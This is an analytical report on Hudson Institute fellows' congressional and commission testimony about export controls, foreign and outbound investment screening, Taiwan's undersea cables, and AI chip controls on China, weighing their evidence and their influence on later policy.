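# Hudson Institute testimony to Congress on Chinese technology and export policy

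## How congressional testimony works and what export policy covers

Fellows of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, have testified to Congress, and to a commission that advises Congress, on technology and economic competition with China. Much of their testimony concerns export controls. These rules require a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses, and they forbid some sales entirely. The fellows set out their views in four statements between 2018 and 2026.

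In *Mario Mancuso Testimony Before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs* (March 14, 2018), Mancuso discussed export controls and the review of foreign investment in American companies. In *The Chinese Communist Party's Economic Challenge to the Free World* (April 15, 2021), Miles Yu told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission how China's economy works. Jason Hsu appeared on a panel about infrastructure and strategic resources at the Commission's hearing on undersea competition, *Part of Your World* (March 2, 2026). In *AI and the American Dream* (June 2026), David Feith urged the Senate Banking Committee to tighten controls on AI chips and the machines that make them.

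### From invitation to printed record

Witnesses testify by invitation. The chair and the majority's staff choose most of a committee's panel, and the minority party usually names a witness too. The invitation also sets the topic, so a witness may leave out a subject only because nobody asked about it. Yu opened by saying that the Commission had asked him to discuss the Chinese economy, the philosophical roots of China's system and the implications for the United States.

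A witness submits a written statement and gives a shorter version aloud. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Modernizing Export Controls* (2018), the official transcript of Mancuso's hearing, shows this process. Chairman Edward Royce put the three witnesses' full statements in the record, gave members five calendar days to submit further questions, and asked Mancuso to summarize. Mancuso's summary left out much of his written statement, including a passage on export controls in the Cold War and an estimate that foreign investment accounts for about 7 million American jobs. Two members later sent written questions, which Congress calls questions for the record, and the committee printed the witnesses' answers in an appendix. A recommendation can appear at any of these stages. After Hsu's hearing, the Commission posted answers from three other witnesses but none from Hsu.

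The House also requires witnesses from outside government to file a disclosure form, usually called Truth in Testimony. It covers federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing and went to the witness or an organization the witness represents. Some joint bodies also use such a form, and the record of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *How China Uses Economic Coercion to Silence Critics* (2021) includes one. The form leaves a gap for think tanks because it does not require a list of corporate donors. A fellow whose institute takes money from a chip company can complete it truthfully without naming the company. The rule binds only House committees, so Mancuso was the only one of the four Hudson witnesses it applied to.

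Congressional committees take evidence at hearings and vote on bills at markups, which are separate meetings where members go through a bill's text, amend it and decide whether to send it to the full chamber. Feith observed this distinction when he told senators that he looked forward to discussing several bills "as you consider whether to mark them up". Members also took evidence when a House subcommittee held a hearing on a single bill, the House Financial Services Committee's *H.R. 4311, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2017*.

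Yu and Hsu testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which is further removed from legislation than a congressional committee. Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to investigate the national security implications of trade with China and to report every year, with recommendations. Its procedure is much like a committee's. The Commission's *An Assessment of the CCP’s Economic Ambitions, Plans, and Metrics of Success* (2021) includes a spoken statement from Yu, a prepared one and a question session with the panel. Congressional leaders appoint the commissioners, who are not legislators and cannot introduce, mark up or vote on bills. A witness's proposal can become law by this route only if the commissioners adopt it and a member of Congress then takes it up and gets it through both chambers.

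### The Hudson Institute and its funders

The Hudson Institute is a tax-exempt charity that aims to promote American leadership. The strategist Herman Kahn founded it in 1961. It spent $26.7 million in 2024, 64 percent of it on national security, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Yu directs its China Center, and former secretary of state Mike Pompeo chairs the center's advisory board. Hsu, who sat in Taiwan's parliament from 2016 to 2020, works on American technological cooperation with allies, according to the Commission's biography, *Jason Hsu, Senior Fellow, Hudson Institute*.

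Testimony is one of several ways Hudson reaches policymakers. On June 25, 2026, the institute hosted Senator Jim Banks and Representative Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, for a discussion of export control policy, according to the Hudson Institute's *Michael Sobolik* page. The Hudson Institute's *Annual Report 2025* mentions several former colleagues who took posts in the State Department, the National Security Council and other agencies.

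It is not always clear how far a fellow speaks for the institute. Mancuso testified in a "personal capacity" and said that his views were his alone, not those of his law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, or its clients, but his disclaimer did not mention Hudson. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had listed him as a Kirkland partner, and he mentioned his Hudson post himself. Yu appeared under two affiliations, Hudson and the Hoover Institution at Stanford. Hudson published a memo adapted from Yu's testimony, *The Chinese Communist Party’s Economic Challenge to the Free World*, and carries Feith's statement on its website. The safest reading is that these are the fellows' own views, which Hudson is willing to publish under its name.

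The Hudson Institute had $32.9 million in revenue in 2024, with 44 percent coming from investments, 24 percent from individuals, 17 percent from foundations, 15 percent from corporations and about 1 percent from government. It accepts money from the US government and from democratic allies, and says it refuses contributions from nondemocratic governments and their citizens. It names donors, grouped by size of gift, and several have a direct stake in export policy. The American holding company of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking equipment, gave between $20,000 and $49,999. Other donors include the chip designer Qualcomm; Meta, which buys very large numbers of AI chips; Taiwan's representative office in the United States; and the Japan External Trade Organization, a Japanese government agency.

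The list gives no purpose for any gift and does not link any donor to any testimony. The donors' interests also don't always match the positions of Hudson's witnesses. Feith, for example, wanted Japanese suppliers to sell China less chipmaking equipment, which would reduce Tokyo Electron's sales. Hudson's disclosure is better than that of many of its peers. About 40 percent of think tanks name no donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, which draws on a database of 75 leading foreign policy institutes.

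### Export controls, CFIUS and outbound screening

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on commercial technology. The rules vary with the technology, the use and the user. At the Senate Banking Committee's September 2022 hearing, *Examining Outbound Investment* (2023), Senator Sherrod Brown gave semiconductors, military intelligence and a Chinese quantum computing company as respective examples. A firm that wants to make a controlled sale applies to BIS for a licence, which the bureau can grant, refuse or grant with conditions. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that cannot receive controlled US goods without a licence. Sometimes it acts less publicly, by sending a company an "is-informed" letter saying that a particular kind of sale needs a licence.

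These powers have rested on a permanent statute since 2018, when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). They cover more than shipments out of the United States. Sharing controlled know-how with a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export. Under the foreign direct product rules, BIS can require a licence to ship goods made abroad if the manufacturer relied on specified American technology, software or equipment. Without these rules, the controls on AI chips would have little effect, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones.

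The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment in American companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2018) describes an interagency body with nine Cabinet members that helps the president oversee the security risks of foreign direct investment. When Mancuso testified, CFIUS could review a deal only if the buyer was a foreign person, the target was a US business and the deal conferred control. Later that year, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) extended reviews to some smaller stakes, such as those in companies with sensitive technology. CFIUS can clear a deal or negotiate conditions, and the president can block it. Export controls apply to technology transfers in any commercial setting, whether or not there is an investment.

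Outbound investment screening covers American investment in sensitive technology companies abroad, mainly in China. It was still a proposal at the 2022 hearing, where senators discussed a bill from Bob Casey and John Cornyn that would have required notice of certain investments and let the president prohibit others. Supporters worried that investors bring operating and managerial skill as well as money. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had spoken of investments that "circumvent the spirit of export controls".

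Senator Pat Toomey, the committee's senior Republican, found that phrase too vague to legislate on. He pointed out that BIS could already block the transfer of technology or procedural know-how to China, including as part of an American investment, and he feared that loosely written rules would be used for protectionism. At most, he argued, the rules should cover direct investments in Chinese entities working on technology that American companies would need a licence to export. Toomey was right about technical know-how, but his objection is weaker for capital and general management skill, which export licences do not cover. The Treasury Department's first outbound rules took effect in January 2025.

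A hypothetical sale shows how the three differ. Suppose an American company designs an AI chip, has it made in Taiwan and agrees to sell 5,000 of the chips to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. A Chinese cloud company owns the operator outright.

Officials at BIS would want to know how powerful the chip is, where it is going, what the buyer will do with it and who owns or controls the buyer. Making the chip in Taiwan would not exempt it from American rules. Ownership is a harder question. According to Feith, controls from 2022 covered Chinese firms at home and abroad, but changes in 2025 appear to have left a gap through which their subsidiaries in places like Malaysia could buy advanced chips. On May 31, 2026, BIS stated that such sales need a licence, so the seller in this example would have to apply for one.

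For goods less sensitive than advanced AI chips, the answer might depend on the Entity List, and the subsidiary could escape the restrictions even if its parent were listed. A 2025 Commerce regulation, the Affiliates Rule, would have automatically extended the restrictions to firms at least 50 percent owned by a listed party, but the administration shelved it. After the chips were delivered, remote access would raise another question, because engineers in China could rent the chips' computing power through a cloud service while the hardware stayed in Malaysia.

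CFIUS would have no role in this sale, because the Chinese company gains no stake in an American business, though it would have one if the Chinese parent tried to buy the chip designer. Officials who screen outbound investment would ask whether American capital was going into the Malaysian operator, and in a plain sale none is. If the designer accepted shares in the operator as part of the payment, the officials would need to know whether the operator's Chinese ownership and AI work brought the deal under the outbound investment rules.

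### Matching testimony to later policy

Laws often resemble what a witness once recommended, but the resemblance alone is poor evidence of influence, and the dates matter more. If a witness proposed a measure before anyone else had, the testimony may have contributed to the law. If the witness endorsed a bill that was already pending, the idea came from elsewhere and the testimony added support at most. Sometimes a witness describes a problem that others later solve by different means, in which case the witness may deserve some credit for the warning but none for the solution.

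The bills for both 2018 laws, ECRA and FIRRMA, had been introduced before Mancuso discussed export controls and CFIUS in March of that year, though Congress passed them within months of his testimony. Royce opened the hearing by telling the House Foreign Affairs Committee that he and its senior Democrat, Eliot Engel, had already introduced the export control bill, and the CFIUS bill dated from 2017. Feith asked senators in his statement to enact a package of bills that was also already before them.

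Even when a witness is the first to propose a measure, other people will have pushed for or against it, some with far larger budgets. Nvidia ran a $10 million lobbying campaign for chip sales to China, and its general counsel spoke with government officials several times a day, according to sources cited in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*.

Dates also matter for affiliation, since think-tank fellows change jobs often. Only a statement made while the witness held a Hudson post counts as Hudson testimony. Michael Sobolik, now a nonresident senior fellow, has testified to Congress several times, but some of those appearances may predate the Hudson post. The Hudson Institute biography doesn't date them, and Sobolik came from another think tank, the American Foreign Policy Council. Mancuso's statement counts, although the committee knew him mainly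 as a lawyer.

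## Three statements on investment, market access and undersea cables, 2018 to 2026

### Mancuso on the two risks of foreign investment

Mancuso (2018), who had run BIS under President George W. Bush, described CFIUS and export controls as a selective "denial strategy", which works only if the United States has things others want and lack. He thought globalization had made that assumption outdated in many areas, though it still generally held for technologies such as AI and robotics.

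Mancuso argued that foreign investment supports national security because it strengthens the economy that pays for the military. He therefore rejected the idea, often heard, that investment policy is a trade-off between economic gains and security. In his view, failing to attract enough harmless investment is itself a long-term security risk, which he called "systemic". Particular acquisitions can also be dangerous, and the government's task is to weigh that danger against the systemic risk. He added that America's share of global foreign investment had been falling, and that this should concern security officials too.

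This is a useful correction because it means blocking a deal can also harm security. But Mancuso gave no method for comparing the two risks, and no estimate of how much investment a stricter CFIUS would drive away. Officials can't easily identify investors who stayed away, so the risk of deterring them is harder to describe concretely than the danger in a specific deal.

He made few recommendations. He listed the three conditions for a CFIUS review and said the committee's reach was "not infinite", but he didn't say which condition Congress should relax. His main advice was to look for gaps in resources and legal authority, and not to rely on CFIUS and export controls alone.

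Mancuso was more definite when members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned him. He told Engel that American strategy should be built around export controls rather than CFIUS, although he later agreed with another member that the country needed both. He said BIS needed more money, more national security expertise and closer ties to the rest of the government, since it sits in a department that mainly serves commerce. He also thought its habits dated from the Cold War and the years after September 11, when officials worried about products outside the United States. Now, he said, some transfers of emerging technology happened inside the country. Allies had once agreed about the Soviet threat and had not been economic rivals, but they now competed with American companies.

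Mancuso distinguished "crown jewels" from merely sensitive technology when discussing what to control. He would not trade away a crown jewel for economic reasons, but he wanted officials to be discerning about what counted as one. He did not think lower-grade semiconductors qualified. American companies needed the scale that foreign sales gave them, he argued, and the United States had no interest in giving foreign producers a protected market.

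### What the 2018 laws changed

Congress passed ECRA and FIRRMA in August 2018 as part of the annual defence authorization act. FIRRMA extended CFIUS review from deals that confer control to some non-controlling investments in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. To be covered, these investments must give the investor something beyond a financial return, such as a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a role in important decisions. FIRRMA also authorized new funding and filing fees for CFIUS.

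None of this shows that Mancuso shaped the law. Members had introduced the bill in November 2017, and he told Royce that it would largely write CFIUS's existing practice into statute. Congress did change the bill in a direction he favoured. It dropped an early provision that would have let CFIUS review some joint ventures and licensing deals through which American companies send technology abroad, and left such transfers to export controls. But the other two witnesses at Mancuso's hearing, the former officials Alan Larson and Kevin Wolf, also wanted export controls to cover these transfers, and Royce's questions suggested that he leaned the same way.

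ECRA requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and Commerce to control their export. Mancuso had used the same phrase in his statement, but this is weak evidence that the statement influenced the law. Wolf pointed out at the hearing that section 109 of the pending bill already contained a process for finding such technologies, publishing draft controls for comment and taking them to allies.

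Commerce carried out this mandate slowly. In November 2018 BIS asked for public comment on 14 broad categories of emerging technology, including AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It did not ask about foundational technologies until August 2020. It then added controls item by item rather than in one comprehensive list, and in 2022 it stopped trying to sort technologies into "emerging" and "foundational". Many of the new controls followed agreements in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. One such control, issued in August 2022, restricted software for designing an advanced type of transistor.

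The delay also affected CFIUS. Technologies that Commerce controls under this part of ECRA count as "critical technologies" under FIRRMA, so leaving one off the list could put some minority investments beyond the committee's new powers. Mancuso's warnings about resources and allies look sound in retrospect, because BIS had to find experts in fields it had rarely regulated, and Wassenaar works by consensus and includes Russia. Pressure from companies to define the technologies narrowly also contributed to the delay.

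### Yu on reciprocity

Yu took a much harder line in 2021 than Mancuso, who had thought that China's technology strategy, if it succeeded, would harm American security but benefit the economic relationship. Yu told the Commission that the Chinese Communist Party regards its struggle with America as zero-sum, and that the United States had to win it.

Yu's central claim was that China enjoys "largely open access to international trade, capital markets and advanced technologies" while the Party keeps control of the economy. The Party can direct labour and materials to projects it favours, and private businesses depend on state banks. Currency controls often prevent foreign investors from taking profits out of China, so those investors put more money in. Chinese state-owned companies sell shares on Western exchanges while hiding financial records from regulators and investors there. Yu concluded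 that taking part in a capitalist system had made a communist state rich enough to threaten that system.

Yu made a broad political argument and offered little evidence on technology. He did not name any technology that China had acquired through open markets, or estimate how much foreign capital had contributed to its military or industries. One of his few figures, that China had arrested at least 27 billionaires in 15 years, concerned property rights.

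Loren Brandt, a University of Toronto economist on the same panel, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that foreign-invested firms' share of China's exports and domestic sales had fallen considerably. He said economic growth had also slowed, mainly because of a sharp drop in productivity growth, which had supplied 70 percent of GDP growth in the first three decades of reform. Brandt conjectured that the Party's top-down policies were a direct cause, which would mean that the central control Yu saw as a source of strength was also holding the economy back.

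Yu's most concrete recommendation was reciprocity on investment. China publishes a "Negative List" of sectors where it bars or restricts foreign investors, and Yu wanted the United States to match it item by item, prohibiting Chinese investment in the same sectors. His examples included agricultural seed, critical minerals mining, news organizations, film studios and cinema chains. He also proposed a way for American companies to report Chinese discrimination to the U.S. government, which could then retaliate on their behalf. He argued that companies were dealing with Beijing alone and hiring well-connected lobbyists to protect their access. He considered China's bans on Facebook and Twitter a problem for the United States, not just for those companies.

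The complaints mechanism makes sense because companies that fear losing the Chinese market have good reason to keep quiet. It would have to protect complainants' identities, but Yu did not say how. The investment proposal is weaker as technology policy because China chooses its closed sectors for its own reasons. Copying its list would restrict Chinese investment in American cinemas but not in sensitive American industries whose Chinese counterparts are open. Larson made a related objection in 2018, telling the House Foreign Affairs Committee that reciprocity was important but CFIUS was the wrong tool for it.

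### From Yu's warning to limits on outbound investment

Yu complained about China's access to capital markets, but he did not ask Congress to restrict American investment in China. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser who testified beside him for the Hoover Institution, asked for such restrictions. He told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that index funds, university endowments, pension funds and venture capital firms should have to stop financing what he called the Chinese empire. He wanted Congress to write into law President Trump's orders against investment in Chinese military companies, and to bar firms on the Entity List from American capital markets.

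In August 2023 President Biden issued a broader order directing the Treasury to prohibit some American investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum computing and AI, and to require notice of others. Members of Congress wanted a statute as well, because a later president can revoke an order. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money Into China's Military Might* (2024) records a hearing on the subject, held two months after the committee unanimously approved a bill, H.R. 6349.

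Chairman Michael McCaul said there that "outside groups like Heritage, Hudson, and American Compass" were among those planning to get the bill signed into law. His remark is good evidence that Hudson supported outbound restrictions, but he did not say what the institute had done, and no Hudson fellow was on the witness list. McCaul traced the effort to Pompeo, who as secretary of state in 2020 had urged an end to American funding of China's national security sectors, when Yu was his China adviser. Hudson's link to the policy may therefore come more from the earlier government work of people now at the institute than from Yu's testimony, which did not propose it.

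The two witnesses in 2024 disagreed about how broad the rules should be. Pottinger, by then at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, wanted rules for entire sectors, because Chinese firms can evade company-by-company sanctions through shell companies and subsidiaries. He wanted to add biotechnology, robotics and space technology, and to cover publicly listed companies and existing investments. Peter Harrell of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also favoured a sector-based approach, but wanted to start with the few technologies where the risks were clearest. Regulators had never done this before, and he feared that a much wider law would force them to restart their work.

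Policy has so far stayed closer to Harrell's view. The Treasury's 2025 rules cover semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The AI rules depend partly on the compute used in training. Americans generally may not invest in a Chinese developer of a system trained with more than 10^25 operations, and they must report investments at lower levels of compute. In December 2025 Congress wrote outbound screening into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of that year's defence authorization act. The law added hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write regulations. Both the rules and the statute exempt most investments in publicly traded securities, so they do not cover much of the index-fund money that Pottinger had criticized in 2021. Neither uses China's Negative List as a model.

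### Hsu on undersea cables

Hsu testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission about physical infrastructure, on which export controls have little effect. He said Taiwan depends on 24 undersea cables, of which 14 run abroad and 10 connect the main island to smaller islands. The cables come ashore at about eight landing stations, concentrated near New Taipei City and Kaohsiung.

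The risk is greatest for Taiwan's outlying islands. On February 2, 2023, a Chinese fishing boat cut one of the two cables serving the Matsu Islands, and six days later a Chinese cargo ship cut the other. About 14,000 residents had slow internet for more than 50 days. Their microwave backup carried 2.2 gigabits per second, while normal demand was 8 to 9. According to Hsu, satellites would help only with essential services in a larger outage, because Taiwan's cables provide more than 100 terabits per second and satellite systems provide a small fraction of that.

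Hsu treated the Matsu cuts as part of a deliberate Chinese campaign of "gray zone" pressure, meaning coercion that stops short of open war. The ships he described behave suspiciously. They have Chinese crews, sail under other countries' flags, change names and switch off their tracking systems. A Taiwanese court sentenced the Chinese captain of one ship, the Hongtai 58, to three years in prison for sabotage after the ship cut a cable to the Penghu Islands in February 2025.

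But a captain's conviction does not prove that Beijing gave the order, and accidents are common. Hsu put the worldwide total at 100 to 200 cable faults a year and attributed five cuts off Vietnam in 2023 mainly to anchors, fishing and natural events. He was too confident about the Baltic Sea, where he said investigators had found that Russian intelligence told the captain of the Chinese ship Yi Peng 3 to cut two cables. Swedish accident investigators reported in April 2025 that they could not establish whether the ship had dragged its anchor deliberately. Whether cuts were deliberate, and who ordered them, matters much more to the case for sanctions than to the case for better monitoring and faster repairs, which also help after accidents.

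Hsu also worried about who builds the cables. HMN Technologies, formerly Huawei Marine Networks, is the world's fourth-largest builder and has completed more than 100 projects. He said American export controls had slowed China down in advanced chips, but withholding American know-how would not stop it from building cables because it already has all the technology it needs to make and lay them.

The United States can still restrict its own companies and landing points, though Beijing can retaliate. Hsu said that since 2020 Washington has refused to license American companies to invest in cable consortia with Chinese firms or in new cables directly to China. China has responded by withholding permits for cables through waters it claims in the South China Sea. Echo and Bifrost, two cables owned by Meta and Google, now take a less efficient route through the Java Sea.

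### Cable bills and the Commission's 2026 report

Hsu gave Congress nine recommendations, several of which endorsed work already under way. He asked it to pass and fund the Taiwan Undersea Cable Resilience Initiative Act (S. 2222), a pending bill on monitoring, repair and intelligence sharing with Taiwan, and to buy repair ships through another bill, the NEPTUNE Act. Two House subcommittees had held a joint hearing on undersea cables in November 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Securing Global Communications* (2025). That same month, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) called for a law to counter Chinese and Russian cable sabotage, including a ban on Chinese ships laying or repairing certain cables. Hsu cited the Commission's 2025 report in his statement, so on some points he was repeating the commissioners'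 earlier findings to them.

Hsu also wanted authority to sanction shipowners, operators, anyone giving material support and the registries that flag the ships, even when the damaged cable was not American. The *Strategic Subsea Cables Act of 2026*, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's rewrite of a pending bill by Senator James Risch and two colleagues, would let the president sanction foreigners who knowingly damage cables or facilitate the damage. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on February 10, three weeks before Hsu testified, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. Two House members introduced a companion bill on March 24 that would also allow these sanctions. Hsu's proposal seems to go further on registries, because a registry can flag a ship without knowing what its crew plans to do.

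Hsu also asked Congress to support landing licence rules that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had adopted in 2025, which he said effectively barred Chinese and Russian entities from cables touching US territory. The FCC had opened the proceeding behind those rules in 2024, before Hsu testified, and it adopted a further order in the same proceeding on June 25, 2026. In *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures*, FCC chairman Carr (2026) linked the order to a wider effort to build secure networks faster. The FCC expects compliance to cost $28.5 million at first and $10.7 million a year after that, according to GAO's *Report Under 5 U.S.C. § 801(a)(2)(A) on a Major Rule*.

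The best test of Hsu's influence is the report for which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission held the hearing. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has a chapter on undersea competition. It makes 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The Taiwanese journalist 陳 (2026) reported in *美報告：組盟國海纜維修隊 納台灣船* that those on cables include a Pacific repair fleet. The transportation secretary would sign operating agreements for American ships and, where necessary, for Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese ones. Repair ships from adversary countries could not work on American cables.

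The fleet is similar to Hsu's proposal for more repair capacity in the western Pacific, but he wanted Congress to authorize buying ships, while the Commission would put qualified ships under contract. Hsu had also said that Taiwan has no repair ship of its own, so its place in the fleet may depend on whether it acquires one, as he separately advised. In written answers that the Commission published after the March hearing, other witnesses said the world has about 65 specialized cable ships, of which about 20 mainly do repairs.

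The Commission's legal proposal was narrower than Hsu's. Hsu wanted the State Department to negotiate a replacement for the 1884 treaty on submarine telegraph cables that would require investigations and provide ways to hold flag states accountable. The Commission proposed amending the American Submarine Cable Act so that prosecutors could charge people who deliberately damage a cable anywhere at sea, if the cable lands in the United States or has an American corporate owner. Congress could do that without other countries' consent, but the change would not cover Taiwan's domestic cables, including those to Matsu, unless an American company held a stake in them.

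## David Feith's 2026 case for controls on AI chips

Export controls have a large effect on the supply of AI chips, which were David Feith's subject when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, 2026. He had been a deputy assistant secretary of state for East Asian and Pacific affairs late in President Trump's first term. In early 2025 he was the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security. He left that April, before most of the decisions he criticized.

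The hearing covered AI and the economy broadly, and Feith was the only witness who focused on export controls. Will Rinehart (2026) reported in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* that AI brings large gains on individual tasks but smaller ones for whole firms. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute warned that technology companies were paying for data centres with risky debt. Mike Flynn spoke for the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 companies, including chip designers and AI developers. He wanted Congress to give BIS more money and staff and let its officials set the technical limits.

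Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had also invited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but he declined, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). As a result, nobody on the panel made the full case for selling AI chips to China.

### From AI's uses to chip controls

Feith began by saying that he expected AI to drive economic growth and military power, and he stressed how precisely people can aim it at individuals. Doctors can tailor treatment to one patient, armed forces can strike particular people, and governments can track someone's voice, movements and purchases. His military examples were Israel's first-night strikes in 2025 on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders and Ukraine's drone attack on aircraft deep inside Russia. He feared that Beijing would build AI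 into a system of government without restraints and then export that system.

Feith argued that compute will probably decide who leads in AI. China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government that can mobilize resources, but it has fewer and worse AI chips. Developers with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. American and allied controls help keep China short of chips, so he wanted Congress to preserve and tighten them.

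The evidence for these steps is uneven. Neither military example shows that a large stock of advanced chips decided the outcome, since good intelligence and cheap drones may have mattered more. Feith offered little support for the claim that more compute brings leadership in AI, beyond the general point that bigger systems perform better. He had much stronger evidence for his comparison of the two countries' chips.

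### The figures on chip quality and output

Feith said Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He cited *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 article by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire compared the two companies' published product plans by total processing performance, which measures how many calculations a chip can do per second. He found a gap of about five times in late 2025, growing to 17 times by the second half of 2027. The 17-times figure is a forecast about chips that were not yet on sale. Feith's figure of eight is harder to account for, but the research group Epoch AI later put the gap between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950 at 6.75 times, within his range.

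Comparing single chips understates China's position in one respect, because Huawei's chips are cheaper. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, and the two chips are level on memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth, the speed at which data moves on and off a chip, often matters more for running a model than for training one. Real-world performance, however, favors Nvidia. McGuire noted that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed only 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip.

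The production figures come from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tighter controls. Its researchers converted every chip into B300-equivalents, so that a chip with half the B300's processing performance counts as half. For 2026 they forecast 6.89 million B300-equivalents from American companies and 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei:

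- 62,000 ÷ 6,890,000 = 0.9 percent
- 160,000 ÷ 6,890,000 = 2.3 percent

Rounded to whole numbers, this is the "1%-2%" that Feith gave the committee.

The low figure for Huawei comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis and the high one from Bloomberg. To estimate the American total, IFP assumed that the world's stock of Nvidia AI chips would grow 2.3-fold during 2026, which would take 4.34 million new B300-equivalents. It then divided that number by 0.63, Nvidia's share of the packaging capacity that nearly all American AI chips need. Feith called the result "U.S. production", which could mislead a listener, because American companies design these chips but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the vast majority of them.

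Later estimates put Huawei's output above Feith's range. Epoch AI expects the company to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is 3.8 percent of Nvidia's output, which equals 23 million H100s. At IFP's conversion rate, Huawei's output is about 230,000 B300-equivalents, some 45 percent more than Feith's upper figure.

The correction barely weakens his argument, because Nvidia alone produces about 25 times as much compute as Huawei. Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign parts. Epoch AI calculated that about 430,000 of the chips could use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled from Samsung or obtained from smugglers. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

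### Smuggled chips and the Super Micro case

Feith also told senators that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of about 660,000. He took these numbers from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). *Diversion and resale* first compiles evidence of diverted or missing chips from indictments and investigative reporting, which points to nearly 300,000. The full estimate, a 90 percent confidence range, also allows for undetected smuggling. The low end is therefore close to the known cases, while the median depends on a judgement about how much undetected smuggling there was.

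Feith's claim that smuggled chips make up "about a third" of China's compute depends on the same judgement. Epoch AI put the known smuggling cases at roughly a quarter of the compute that China had bought legally or produced itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources. If the median estimate of 660,000 is added, smuggled chips make up 35 percent of the total. The lowest estimate gives a share of about a fifth, and the highest gives more than half.

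Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

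The largest known case also involves Malaysia. In March 2026 federal prosecutors indicted a co-founder and board director of Super Micro, a server company and one of Nvidia's biggest customers. They alleged a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. Feith added that, according to Reuters, Super Micro's buyers included two Chinese universities with military ties that were already on the Entity List. Epoch AI drew on indictments, so its count may already include this case.

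Feith treated smuggling as a sign that the policy is "biting", and it does show that Chinese buyers want American chips and cannot get enough of them legally. But if smuggling doubled, the controls would be working less well, even though Chinese demand would look stronger. Feith also complained, rightly, that officials had done little to stop the smuggling.

In IFP's scenarios for 2026, American companies would acquire 31 times as much new AI compute as Chinese companies if there were no chip exports to China and no smuggling. That ratio would fall to about 11 if smugglers took 4 percent of American chips, and to about two if Washington let Nvidia sell China a cut-down version of its best chip and Chinese companies stockpiled it.

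IFP based its 4 percent on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI's median comes to a similar share of the American chips made in 2024 and 2025. On these assumptions, leaky controls preserve far more of the American lead than open sales would, and stopping the leaks would nearly triple that lead.

### Have controls slowed Chinese AI?

Sceptics say the controls have failed because China keeps advancing. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argued that China had already shown controls would not stop it from innovating in the longer term. Huang has called China "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, a remark McGuire disputed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) made the narrower case that controls on hardware alone will not keep China from developing advanced AI.

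Feith replied that controls work where they hit real chokepoints. His best example was extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers use to print the finest circuits. The United States has worked with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep the necessary machines out of China. Epoch AI expects this restriction to keep SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, at roughly the 5-nanometre level until at least the end of the decade. Huawei's chips perform about as well as Nvidia's did four years ago.

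On chips, then, Feith has the stronger argument. But the controls are meant to slow Chinese AI, and at the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of hardware. Rinehart wrote that the controls had pushed Chinese companies to get more from limited chips, and that this helped explain why they release open models.

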